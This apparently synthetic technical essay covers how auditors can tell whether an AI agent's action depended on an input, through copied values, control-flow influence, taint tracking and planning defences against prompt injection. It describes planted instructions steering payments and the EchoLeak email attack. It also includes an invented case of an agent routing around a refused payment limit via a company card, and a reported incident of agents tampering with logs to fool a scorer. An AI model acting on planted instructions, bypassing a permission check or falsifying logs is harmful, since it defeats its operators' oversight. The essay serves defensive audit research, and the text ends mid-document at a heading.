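# What it means for an AI agent's action to depend on an input: definitions of influence for audit logs

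## What an agent's log records and what auditors ask of it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary program code, called the harness, carries out the choice. The model takes in text and produces text, and the harness turns some of that output into operations such as running a command, querying a database, sending an email or paying a bill. The harness can also log the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers use these logs for debugging, and after an agent has done harm, auditors use them to reconstruct what happened.

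Suppose an agent pays the wrong account. The log may list forty things the agent had read by then, and the auditor wants to know which of them the payment depended on. "Depended on" can mean at least four things, and establishing one does not establish the others. Value reuse means that content from an input reappears in the action, copied or transformed. Control-flow dependence means that an input helps decide whether an action happens, or which one, without leaving any content in it. Counterfactual dependence means that the action, or its probability, would have been different had the input been absent or different. Causal mediation divides an input's effect into a part that passes through certain intermediate steps and a part that does not.

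### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call. A tool is any function that the harness can run for the model. After running the tool, the harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

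The user's request is only a small part of what the model receives, even at the start. Before the request, Codex inserts a description of the current permissions, any instructions from the user's configuration file, further instructions from several other places, and a note of the current directory. OpenAI's server also adds a system message. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so it resends the accumulated history with every call.

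Some notation makes the later definitions exact. The context at step $t$, written $c_t$, is all the text that the model receives when it chooses its next action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents with agents, defines context in the same way, as all the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) available to the model. A context consists of inputs, $c_t = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where an input is one identifiable part such as a user message, a file, a tool result, a memory note or another agent's message. The model's output $m_t$ usually contains some reasoning and a tool call. That tool call, with its arguments, is the action $a_t$, and the tool's result is $o_t$. Then

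$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, m_t,\, o_t).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in context $c_t$, whatever reasoning it writes first. The symbol $\sim$ means that the action is one random draw from those probabilities. A run is the whole sequence from the user's request to the end. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong, represents runs similarly, as a sequence of steps, each with an action and, where there is one, an observation.

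Auditing an agent's actions is difficult because the model samples them and because its context accumulates. The same context can produce a different action on another occasion, and an ordinary log records only the action sampled at each step, not the probabilities of the alternatives. Nearly everything that enters the context early in a run is also still there late in it. In Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so a web page from step 3 is still in the context at step 50, and its position alone doesn't make it a more or less likely influence on the action than anything else there.

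When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so $c_{t+1}$ is no longer $c_t$ with additions. The harness also receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary, with the rest encrypted. A log on the user's side can therefore record everything the harness handled and still lack part of what the model processed.

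### Recorded, inferred and declared

OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software logs, has a draft format for agents. In the sample in its *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model then requests a tool named `get_weather` with the argument "Paris". The log records the message and the call but not the connection between them. A reader can easily infer that "Paris" came from the message, since the context holds only that one short message. With forty documents in the context, the log would have the same form, but the inference would be much less reliable. A log in the draft format may contain even less, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the chat history and system instructions opt-in fields, while it recommends token counts for every call.

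*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, defines nine relations that can hold between the items in a run and examines how someone could establish that each one holds. "Use" holds when the harness supplied an item to a step, and "generate" holds when a step produced an item. The software records both as it runs, so anyone can read them from the log. "Depend on" holds when the step would have had different arguments, or otherwise behaved differently, had the item been absent or different. No log contains this fact, because it concerns a run that never took place. Someone has to infer it by replaying the run, removing the item and running the model again (ablation), injecting faults, or tracking how information flows through the system.

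In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a step may use ten items and depend on only one. An auditor who treats use as dependence would count every document in the context as a cause. Wang and colleagues also do not count temporal order as a relation. Order is a property of timestamps, so a payment is not linked to a web page just because it follows the page in the log.

They use "depend on" more narrowly than in everyday usage, only for how a step came out, and use a separate relation, "trigger", for whether the step happened at all. Counterfactual dependence, as defined above, covers both. The separate relation is useful because triggering is the one kind of causal link that software can sometimes record directly. If the harness has a fixed rule to retry after an error, it can log that the error triggered the retry. If the model generated the retry after receiving the error, an auditor has to infer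 the link.

Auditors can also consult the agent's own account of why it acted. Wang and colleagues call a relation that rests on such an account "declared" and rank it as the weakest kind. A model's written reasoning is part of its output, not a measurement of the computation that produced the action. The reasoning can therefore name a document that had no effect on the action and leave out a memory note that did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, still want investigators to have this reasoning because it can contain false assumptions or openly stated plans, but they also warn that it is not always faithful to the process behind the action. A declared reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test.

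Whether an input justified an action is a separate question from whether it influenced the action. An agent may make a payment because of a false note in its memory, which is not a good reason to pay. It may also have a contract in its context that justifies a payment it would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues use a separate relation, "support", for justification. A third party can judge support by comparing the contents of the input and the action, without knowing anything about the run.

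Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, tried to reconstruct dependence from logs after the fact, using six collections of agent runs that ranged from customer-service databases to coding and web browsing. Zhao drew links between steps based on which records and files the logs showed each step touching. In one of the database collections, the log did not show which earlier lookup a change to the database had relied on, so Zhao linked each change to all of them. Zhao then compared the reconstructed links with scrambled ones, which kept the number of earlier steps that each step relied on but changed which steps they were. On average, the reconstructed links predicted failed runs no better than the scrambled ones, though they might have done so if they had captured what the agents really relied on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the average difference over the six collections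 was −0.0003, and no single collection showed a significant difference after statistical correction.

This is a narrow result, and Zhao presents it as one. Two of the four features in the prediction could not change under scrambling, which limited what the test could detect, and another method might do better. It is still a reason to distrust diagrams in which arrows between log entries look like causes. Some designers of logging systems disclaim that reading outright. The records in *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under controlled permissions, contain "causal links", but its documentation explains that these encode structural relations among records and that the system makes no claim about what caused the model's choice. (Zhao also uses the word "declared", for reads and writes that extra logging captures. That is a kind of recording, and has nothing to do with an agent's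 stated reasons.)

### Three purposes of an audit

The purpose of an audit determines how much it matters whether an input produced an action or was merely present. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company's agent that reads customer records and emails somebody information that it should not have disclosed. Afterwards, people want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper groups compliance and responsibility under "accountability", but it helps to separate them because they call for different evidence.

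Accountability, in the narrower sense, concerns who must answer for an action and which rule it is judged against. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about European government, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's actors are people and organisations. Under this definition, the company that deployed an agent presumably answers for a payment the agent makes, since a language model has no obligation to a forum and nothing to lose from its judgement.

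The forum also needs a rule. Nian and colleagues concentrate on rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement that the user approve a certain tool before its use. They allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks a field needed to decide. Evidence of influence alone does not establish whether the agent complied. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that the same record may be a legitimate basis for choosing a tool and an impermissible source for one of that tool's arguments. In an accountability audit, auditors therefore ask about authorised influence, which is the influence that the user or the system's rules allow a given input to have on a given action.

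Incident investigators try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and they can succeed without finding anybody at fault. Ezell and colleagues draw on aviation and other safety-critical fields to sort the possible causes into system factors such as training and filters, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and what they call cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute. They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported by researchers in 2025, that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public accounts establish that Copilot received the email and could reveal the data, but not whether it failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted request or told them apart and complied anyway. A fix for one of these failures might not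 fix the other.

Investigations of this kind are laborious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants investigators to establish the conditions of an incident, the safeguards in force and the course of the agent's reasoning, and then ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to fool the automatic scorer, so an investigator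 may have to establish that the logs are intact before using them to determine what caused an action.

Blame assignment divides fault among people and organisations. In a payment case, these might include the user who gave a careless instruction, the company that set the permissions, the developer of the model, the supplier of a tool and the outsider who planted a false account number. Nian and colleagues describe the typical chain as user, agent, add-on skill, tool and outside service, and observe that a log often identifies only the component that carried out the final call. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of systems with several agents, stresses that the readers of such a finding have legal stakes in it and that somebody may attack the record itself. It distinguishes blame assignment from dividing credit among cooperating agents during training. According to *AUDITA*,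 the formulas usually used to divide credit work badly as measures of responsibility.

Assigning blame also depends heavily on inference. A log can record that one agent sent another a message. Wang and colleagues point out that it never records that the outcome would have been different without the message, though a claim that the sender is responsible for the outcome usually assumes this.

### Five test cases

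The following cases are invented, and small enough that everything relevant about them is known. In each, a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent can read files and web pages. It pays by calling a tool that takes an account number, an amount and a method, either standard transfer or instant wire.

- COPY. The agent opens a file of supplier details and calls the payment tool with the account number that it finds there. No other input contains the number.
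- SWITCH. The agent takes the account number and the amount from the invoice. It then visits a web page with a line warning that funds must arrive today, and because of that line it chooses an instant wire over a standard transfer. No text from the page appears in the call. The name of the method comes from the tool's own description.
- DUPLICATE. Two files in the context carry the same false account number. The agent reads both and pays that account. Either file would have been enough for it to do so.
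- RELAY. An agent reads a false account number in a document and saves it to memory as the supplier's number. Days later a second agent, in a separate run, loads the memory note and pays that account. The document itself is not in the second agent's context.
- REFUSAL. The agent calls the payment tool, and a permission check refuses the call because the amount is above a limit. The refusal enters the context as a tool result. The agent then calls a different tool, which charges the invoice to a company card, and this call goes through.

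## Dependence as copied content

An auditor who finds a wrong account number in a payment call will probably begin by searching the log for that number. This is a search for value reuse, the most concrete of the four kinds of dependence. Let the action $a_t$ be a tool call with arguments $v_1, \dots, v_m$. Value reuse holds between an input $x$ and an argument $v_k$ when both of these conditions hold:

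1. Match: $x$ contains a piece of content $s$ such that $v_k = f(s)$. Here $f$ either leaves $s$ as it is (a verbatim copy) or transforms it while carrying content over, as reformatting, translation, summary and arithmetic do.
2. Origin: the model took $v_k$ from that occurrence of $s$ and not from somewhere else.

If an argument combines several pieces, so that $v_k = f(s_1, \dots, s_r)$, value reuse holds for every input that supplied one of them. The auditor has to decide in advance which functions $f$ count, because for any two strings some function turns one into the other, and without a restriction every input would match every argument.

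Anyone with the log can check whether an argument matches an input, at least when the copy is verbatim. Whether the argument came from that input depends on the process that produced it. Databases and ordinary programs can record exactly where a value came from, and the methods now used for agents are based on theirs.

### Copying in databases and ordinary programs

*Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a value in a database query's result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the value appears. Where-provenance is the location or locations the query extracted the value from. For agents, the counterpart of where-provenance is value reuse.

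*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses a travel website to illustrate the difference between supplying a value and being necessary for it to appear. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, including HarborCruz with 831-3000, and another lists tours, including a HarborCruz boat trip to Monterey. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one row of the result is "HarborCruz, 831-3000". The where-provenance of the phone number, meaning the place it was copied from, is the phone cell in HarborCruz's row of the agencies table. The number was not copied from the boat trip's row, but without that row HarborCruz would not be in the result.

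Where-provenance is exact because a query consists of a few kinds of operation, and each has a rule for passing on labels. Filtering rows leaves the labels on the surviving values unchanged. When an operation merges identical rows, the merged value takes the labels of all of them. A constant written into the query has no sources. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance* documents a working version for PostgreSQL that traces each value to a table, row and column. The feature is off by default because it slows every query.

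Even here, equal values do not show where a value was copied from. The name HarborCruz appears in both tables, and a programmer can write the query to print it from either one. The two versions give the same result on every possible database, but Cheney and colleagues show that the name's where-provenance (the cell it came from) differs between them, so one has to read the query to find it.

Taint tracking applies similar bookkeeping to running programs. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) modified the Android phone system to store 32 label bits beside every variable in memory, one for each kind of sensitive data, such as location or contacts. When a program computed one variable from others, the system gave it their labels. When labelled data reached the network, the system logged the label, the application and the destination. In a test of 30 popular applications, 15 sent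 users' locations to advertising servers. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 32%.

TaintDroid tracked copies and computations, which are called explicit flows. It missed implicit flows, in which a program tests a secret value and then writes unlabelled data that depends on the outcome. Enck and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. TaintDroid also did not track data inside the phone's built-in libraries. It labelled each library function's result after the function ran, which worked because Enck and colleagues knew how data moved through those functions.

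### A language model in between

Nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model. An auditor could still treat the model as a sealed unit and give its output the labels of everything in its context. If the agent has read forty documents, the account number in its payment call would then carry forty labels. This is safe as a security rule because it leaves no source out, but it doesn't help the auditor find the document the number came from.

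The alternative is to compare the input text with the output text. Exact matching works when the model copies word for word but fails when it paraphrases, summarises or translates, so *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) adds a comparison of meanings. The usual method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two passages as related if their lists are close enough. The resulting score measures similarity, which is not proof of copying. Two unrelated invoices written from the same template may well score higher than a warning and the agent's one-line summary of it.

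This difficulty remains even when the labels are kept outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) keeps them there to protect private records, but still needs a separate model call to judge whether a rewritten text discloses a record.

### Recording the source of each argument

Designers of logging systems have tried to avoid guesswork by recording sources during the run. Many start from PROV, a general vocabulary for describing the history of data, published by the web standards body W3C. PROV describes data, the processes that use and generate it, and the people or software responsible for those processes. Its "derived from" relation links one piece of data to another and covers much more than copying. The definition that makxdekkers (2018) quotes in a W3C discussion includes "the construction of a new entity based on a pre-existing entity".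 This would include both an account number copied from a file and a report loosely inspired by that file.

In the group that drafted PROV, Miles objected that such a general relation conveys very little, so calling quotation a special case of it adds nothing. Klyne thought it was hard to tell whether the older item in a derivation had contributed anything, and proposed leaving finer distinctions to each application.

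*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents. A programmer adds a marker to each tool's code so that the software records the tool's inputs and outputs. The programmer also puts a wrapper around the model so that the software records each prompt and response. PROV's relations connect these records. A model call "used" a prompt, a response "was generated by" the call, and a tool run "was informed by" the call.

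Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics simulation proposes settings, a program scores them, and an agent picks one. To find out what led to the choice for layer $i$, a user follows the links back to the scores, the simulation results and the agent's choice for layer $i-1$, and from there to the sensor readings. This gives a complete list of what was available to the agent, but because each choice is linked to the one before it, the history of the choice for layer 1,000 includes every earlier layer. In the terms of Wang and colleagues' survey, these links record use, not dependence. They also connect whole items, so they do not identify which input supplied a particular number.

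Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, track sources at the level of the single argument. Their system is a defence against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something that the agent will read. The tracking works as follows:

1. Before the run, the software adds reporting instructions to the agent's system prompt, and adds fields to each tool's description in which the model must report where every argument came from.
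2. When the model makes a call, it gives each argument a set of sources, chosen from the user's prompt and the earlier tool calls. It also tags the argument as "verbatim", "derived" or "generated".
3. The software removes the extra fields, so the tool receives only the ordinary arguments.
4. It draws an arrow from each reported source to the new call, labelled with the argument's name.
5. Whatever the model reported, the software searches for the argument's value in the results of earlier tools that return text from outsiders, such as emails. The search ignores capitals, matches whole words and skips values of fewer than three characters, which would often match by chance.

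The search in step 5 can expose a false report. If the model reports that an account number came from the user, but the exact number appears in an email, the software detects the match. Without this check, the arrows would depend entirely on the model's reports. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports are sometimes wrong, that an attacker may influence them, and that their checks reduce reliance on the reports but don't remove it. The checks help least with "derived" values, because there may be no string to find.

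In tests on 5,380 recorded runs, the full system allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and stopped 96.8% of the attacks. These figures measure blocking decisions, which also depend on a trained classifier, a list of known values and a second model, so they do not establish how often the reported sources were correct. The string search is the only method an auditor can start after the harm has occurred, because someone must install the reporting before the run.

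### False matches and missed copies

Suppose the user's message and an email that the agent reads later both contain the supplier's account number. Both inputs satisfy the match condition, but the model may have taken the number from the message alone. In a database, the text of the query would show which source the value came from. There is no such text here, so an auditor who reports only the email may be mistaking a coincidental match for dependence.

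Short and common values also match by chance, and a rough calculation shows how much length matters. Suppose the context contains 200 three-digit numbers, each equally likely to be any of the 900 from 100 to 999. The probability that at least one of them equals a given three-digit payment amount is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{899}{900}\right)^{200} \approx 0.20.$$

With 200 ten-digit account numbers, the same calculation gives about 2 in 100 million. Real values are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Many amounts are round and many documents carry today's date, so chance matches on these are more common than it suggests, and a minimum length of three characters excludes neither. A match on a long, arbitrary string is therefore good evidence that the value came from one of the places where it appears, but a match on a date is hardly evidence.

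A string search can miss copied content when the agent has reworded or reformatted it. A web page might warn that customs will hold the goods until the supplier has its money, and the agent might write "urgent, shipment blocked" in the payment's reference field. The reference carries over content from the warning but shares no words with it. Reformatting can also hide a copy, for example when the agent removes the spaces from an account number, though a program can correct for that by stripping spaces from both texts before comparing them.

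Computed values are harder to trace. If an invoice gives a net price of 1,000 and a separate file gives a tax rate of 20%, the agent pays 1,200, which appears in neither. The auditor could test whether the amount is a sum or product of numbers in the context, but many amounts would equal the sum of some pair by chance, since 200 numbers form 19,900 pairs and there are only 9,000 four-digit whole numbers. Searching for more kinds of transformation finds copies that were missed but also produces more false matches.

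### The five cases

- COPY. Value reuse holds between the file of supplier details and the account number. No other input contains the number, so a string search is enough to establish the origin as well as the match.
- SWITCH. Value reuse holds for the invoice, which supplied the account number and the amount, and for the tool's description, which supplied the name of the payment method. It does not hold for the web page, although the page is the reason for the instant wire. For the one argument that the page changed, a perfect tracker would point to the tool's description.
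- DUPLICATE. Both files match, and the log does not reveal which one the model copied from, if it was only one. The careful verdict is the set of both files. A tracker that stops at the first match would name one file and clear the other.
- RELAY. In the second agent's run, value reuse holds for the memory note. The document is not in that context, so the trail ends at the note unless the memory system stored the note's own source with it. TaintDroid dealt with the equivalent problem by keeping labels on files. An auditor who has the logs of both runs can also search the first one for the number.
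- REFUSAL. The invoice supplied the details of the card charge, and the refusal supplied nothing. If the refusal message happens to repeat the amount, a string search will link it to the second call. The refusal did influence that call, so the link would be correct, but only by luck.

### The case for value reuse, and the main objection

Tracking copied content adds little time to a run. In Agent-Sentry, the classifier and the list of known values, which use the recorded sources, together add less than 10 milliseconds. A third party can check a verbatim match by comparing two pieces of text, without having access to the model or trusting whoever ran the search. The method doesn't require running the agent again, so it still works after the developer has withdrawn the model. When the harm lies in a value, such as a wrong account number, the match also identifies the record that needs correcting.

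A value's origin can also distinguish cases that the value alone cannot. In one of Sequeira and Iqbal's examples, some users want to email a contact named Lily White. In another task, the user only asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text contains an instruction to email her. A list of permitted addresses would either include hers and allow the attack, or omit it and block the genuine emails. Her address is the same string in both cases, but in the attack it came from a tool's result instead of the user.

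The main objection is that copying shows where a value came from but not why the agent used it. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file called `bills.txt`. In an ordinary run, the agent copies the account number from the bill. In an attack, somebody has added a line to the file telling the agent to use another account, and the agent copies that number. Both runs produce the same source record, which shows one account number taken from `bills.txt`. Agent-Sentry passes such cases to a second model, which compares the payment with the user's request and checks the file for commands. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that this will not reliably stop a forged invoice that looks real. When the record shows only that content flowed from an item to a claim, Wang and colleagues call the item a "candidate", because it may have contributed to the claim without supporting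 it.

The objection matters most when an auditor finds no copy and concludes that an input played no part, and less when the auditor only wants to know how a false number got into a payment. Cheney and colleagues prove that, for the queries they study, any location a value was copied from belongs to a row in the why-provenance of the result. But a row can be in the why-provenance even if no value was copied from it, like the row for the boat trip to Monterey. The web page in SWITCH has the same role as that row.

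## Dependence as steering the choice of action

An action $a_t$ has a control-flow dependence on an input $x$ when $x$ helps determine whether the agent calls a tool, which tool it calls, or which of the values available from other inputs it passes. In SWITCH, the web page only determines which of two methods the agent uses and supplies no part of the payment.

Computer scientists faced this problem in ordinary programs in the 1970s and dealt with it by analysing the source code. An agent's decisions have no source code to analyse, so designers have had to adapt the method.

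### Branches in ordinary programs

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, wanted a compiler to check that a program could not leak confidential data into public results. Finding copies was the easy part. The difficulty lay in programs like this one, where $x$ is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

```
y := 1
if x = 0
then y := 0
```

Both values that $y$ can take are constants in the program, and no instruction copies $x$. Yet $y$ always equals $x$ at the end, so anyone who can read $y$ learns the secret. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow, the kind that TaintDroid missed. In an implicit flow, the program moves some other value into $y$, here a constant, and $x$ determines whether it does so.

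When $x$ is 1, the last line does not run. Software that only monitored the run would record that $y$ received the constant 1, but not that this value reveals the secret. Denning and Denning therefore check the program before it runs. For each conditional statement, the compiler finds every variable that either branch could change, and requires that the data in the condition be allowed to flow to all of them.

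Later systems often apply the rule with a program-counter label. Let the label $\ell(v)$ of a value be the set of inputs that it may depend on. The program-counter label, $pc$, is the set of inputs that may have decided whether the program reached its current point. When the program enters a branch with condition $b$ and assigns an expression $e$ to $y$, the labels become

$$pc' = pc \cup \ell(b), \qquad \ell(y) = pc' \cup \ell(e).$$

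In the example, $pc'$ contains $x$, so $y$ gets the label $x$ even though the constant 0 has no label. The analysis has to give $y$ this label whichever way the branch goes, to cover the case where the last line does not run.

The check reports some flows that cannot happen. If a program copies $z$ into $y$ only when $x$ both equals 0 and differs from 0, the copy never happens, but the compiler still counts it as a flow. An exact check is impossible because it would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no program can do.

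Labels of this kind protect a property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. A program $P$ has it if any two starting states that differ only in their secrets lead to the same public results:

$$s =_{\text{public}} s' \;\Longrightarrow\; P(s) =_{\text{public}} P(s').$$

An action is counterfactually independent of an input if changing the input would not change the action. An auditor can use labels to establish this independence without a second run, but not to establish that an input made a difference. If a sound analysis leaves $x$ out of the label of $y$, then changing $x$ cannot change $y$. If the label includes $x$, changing $x$ may or may not change $y$. For example, if a program sets $y$ to 5 in both branches of a conditional, $y$ gets the label of the condition even though it is always 5.

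For an agent, the corresponding condition is that $\pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$ stays the same whatever text replaces the input. A language model would seldom meet this condition exactly, because almost any change to the context is likely to shift some probabilities slightly.

### The branch inside the model

The page's warning in SWITCH acts as the condition in an `if` statement, but no statement in the harness tests it. The model receives the page with the rest of its context and produces a call. As Cai and colleagues point out, the branching happens inside the network's weights. So there is no expression whose label could enter $pc$, and no list of what the agent would have done otherwise.

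*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem. It concludes that, for now, one can only assume that an output carries the labels of everything in the model's input.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies that assumption. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to messages, tool calls and individual arguments. If labels are sets of inputs, the rule for the basic version of their agent is

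$$\ell(a_t) = \ell(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \ell(x_n).$$

In practice, their labels are usually coarser and record whether data is trusted and who may read it. A tool's result takes the labels of the call and of any data the tool read. Before a consequential call, the software checks the label and blocks the call if it contains anything untrusted.

In SWITCH, the payment would carry the labels of the user's request, the invoice, the tool's description and the web page. The rule labels the payment with the page without any knowledge of how the model reached its decision, but it also adds labels for everything else the agent has read, and every later action in the run carries the same labels. Security researchers call this label creep.

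The rule also misses influence that prevents a call, because only calls that happen can carry labels. If the page had persuaded the agent not to pay, there would be no call to label, just as the last line of Denning and Denning's program leaves no trace when $x$ is 1. Costa and colleagues therefore promise explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any given sequence of tool calls, secret data cannot affect public results, but the sequence itself may depend on secrets, so someone who can see the sequence may learn about them. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects once the agent might have read a secret.

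### Hiding data from the model

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping data out of the context. When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted or more confidential, the software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls `send_message` with `#read_emails_0` as the message, and the software fills in the text. The emails make up the whole message, but the model never receives them, so they cannot have steered its decision to send it.

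FIDES keeps one label for the choice of tool and another for each argument, so its records separate data that may have steered the choice of tool from data that only supplied arguments. Few other records make that distinction. With policy checks switched off, the extra machinery caused a fairly small drop in task completion, 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

In SWITCH, the agent would have to learn something about a hidden page before acting on it. It could ask a second, isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the page requires the funds to arrive today. The answer would carry the page's label and have a Boolean type, so it could convey at most one bit from the page. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept such answers even for consequential actions. An auditor would gain a logged question and answer, which are much more informative than a label. But one bit is enough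 to choose between the two payment methods in SWITCH. The limit restricts how many alternatives the page can select among, not how much money depends on the selection.

### Dropping labels that made no difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Their method works as follows:

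1. The software runs the model on the full context $C$ and obtains an output $y$.
2. For a less restrictive label $L'$, it forms the smaller context $C_{L'}$, which contains only the documents that $L'$ covers. It accepts $L'$ if $U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C_{L'}) \le \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen tolerance. Here $U$ is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds each token of $y$ on average. A text that the model is certain of has perplexity 1.
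3. It continues towards less restrictive labels until none passes the test.
4. It picks one of the remaining labels, runs the model again on the smaller context, and uses the new output with that label.

The second run justifies the smaller label because the dropped documents were not in the context that produced the final output. An auditor can't redo a payment that has already gone out and can only run the comparison in step 2, which tests what the model would have done without the input.

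On each of three datasets, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and a label less restrictive than the full context's in at least 50%. In more than 85% of cases in the dataset of agent conversations, its label was less restrictive than that of a baseline that relied on the model's introspection. The method is guaranteed to find every minimal label if adding a document never makes the output harder to predict, but Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this condition does not always hold.

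Averaging over tokens is a problem when an input only steers. Suppose the instant-wire call is 20 tokens long, and only the token that names the method depends on the page. With the page its probability is 0.9, without the page it is 0.1, and the model is certain of all the other tokens. The perplexity of the call then rises from

$$0.9^{-1/20} \approx 1.005 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1^{-1/20} \approx 1.122.$$

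A tolerance of 0.2 would drop the page's label, even though the page made the wire nine times as likely. In a call of 100 tokens, the score would rise by only about 0.02. Anyone using this kind of score to detect steering should apply it only to the tokens that express the choice.

Newer methods use the model's internal computations. *Sightline* (2026) relies on attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text. It proves that, to a first approximation, an input reaches the output only through attention to that input, and that weak attention does not rule an input out. In an agent, the method removed about half of the unnecessary labels, meaning those from inputs that did not flow to the output. *GIF* (2026) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input. In one example, it assigned zero flow to an address in a user's private notes,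 while a score based on the last layer's attention gave 9%. But removing a whole web page is not a small change, so a zero from *GIF* may not settle a case like SWITCH.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a separate model to check whether a proposed output discloses a protected record. That model would not detect the steering in SWITCH, because the payment contains nothing from the page to compare.

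### Moving the branch into a plan

A designer can take the hidden decisions out of the model instead of labelling them. In CaMeL, a 2025 design, one model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrives. A second, isolated model reads the outside data and can supply values to the program but cannot change it. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.

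Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, follow the same approach with a deliberately small planning language. It has six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question an isolated model, display something to the user, branch on a condition, and loop. A SPA plan for SWITCH might look like this:

1. Read the invoice and store it as `inv`.
2. Fetch the web page and store it as `page`.
3. Ask the isolated model whether `page` requires payment today, and store the answer as `urgent`.
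4. If `urgent` is true, pay the account and amount in `inv` by instant wire. Otherwise pay them by standard transfer.

The program-counter label now has a condition to work with. A step $s$ that uses the values $v_1, \dots, v_k$ has the label

$$\ell(s) = pc \cup \ell(v_1) \cup \dots \cup \ell(v_k),$$

and inside both branches of a condition $b$, $pc' = pc \cup \ell(b)$. (SPA's actual labels are levels of confidentiality and trust, which combine by the same pattern.) The isolated model's answer inherits the label of `page`, so the instant wire carries the labels of the request, the invoice and the page. The standard transfer in the other branch carries the same labels, and rightly so, because a different page would have led to a different method. A page that the agent fetched for some other purpose would not appear. SPA also stores the isolated model's answers, so an auditor could find out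 which way the branch went and on what answer.

This precision requires the plan to include the branch in advance. SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs, and never returns results to it. If the user only asks the agent to pay an invoice, nothing prompts the planner to include a condition about urgency. Without one, the page's warning cannot change the method. SPA would then prevent SWITCH instead of recording it, and would also prevent useful reactions to unexpected information.

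The strict version also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them, mainly because the checks reject plans that pass untrusted tool output to a tool requiring trusted input. They would reject, for example, a plan to pay an account number taken from an outside supplier's invoice. The checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, so the fixed plan already provided most of the protection. Software that recorded the labels for later audits, without blocking anything, would presumably avoid the drop in completed tasks.

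*LLM-as-Code* (2026) raises a more basic objection to plans written by models. The model samples the plan just as it would sample an action, so control moves from the action to the plan but stays inside the model. Anything in the planner's context may have steered its choice of steps. In SPA, constants in the plan take the label of the user's request, but in the standard mode the planner also reads the descriptions of the installed tools. A malicious description could lead it to write "instant wire" into the plan, and those words would be labeled as coming from the user. Another mode hides the descriptions, but with it SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks even without label checks, largely because the software often failed to match the tools the model had made up to real ones. *LLM-as-Code* instead proposes that ordinary program code control the sequence of steps and call the model within them.

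### Searching for steering in a log

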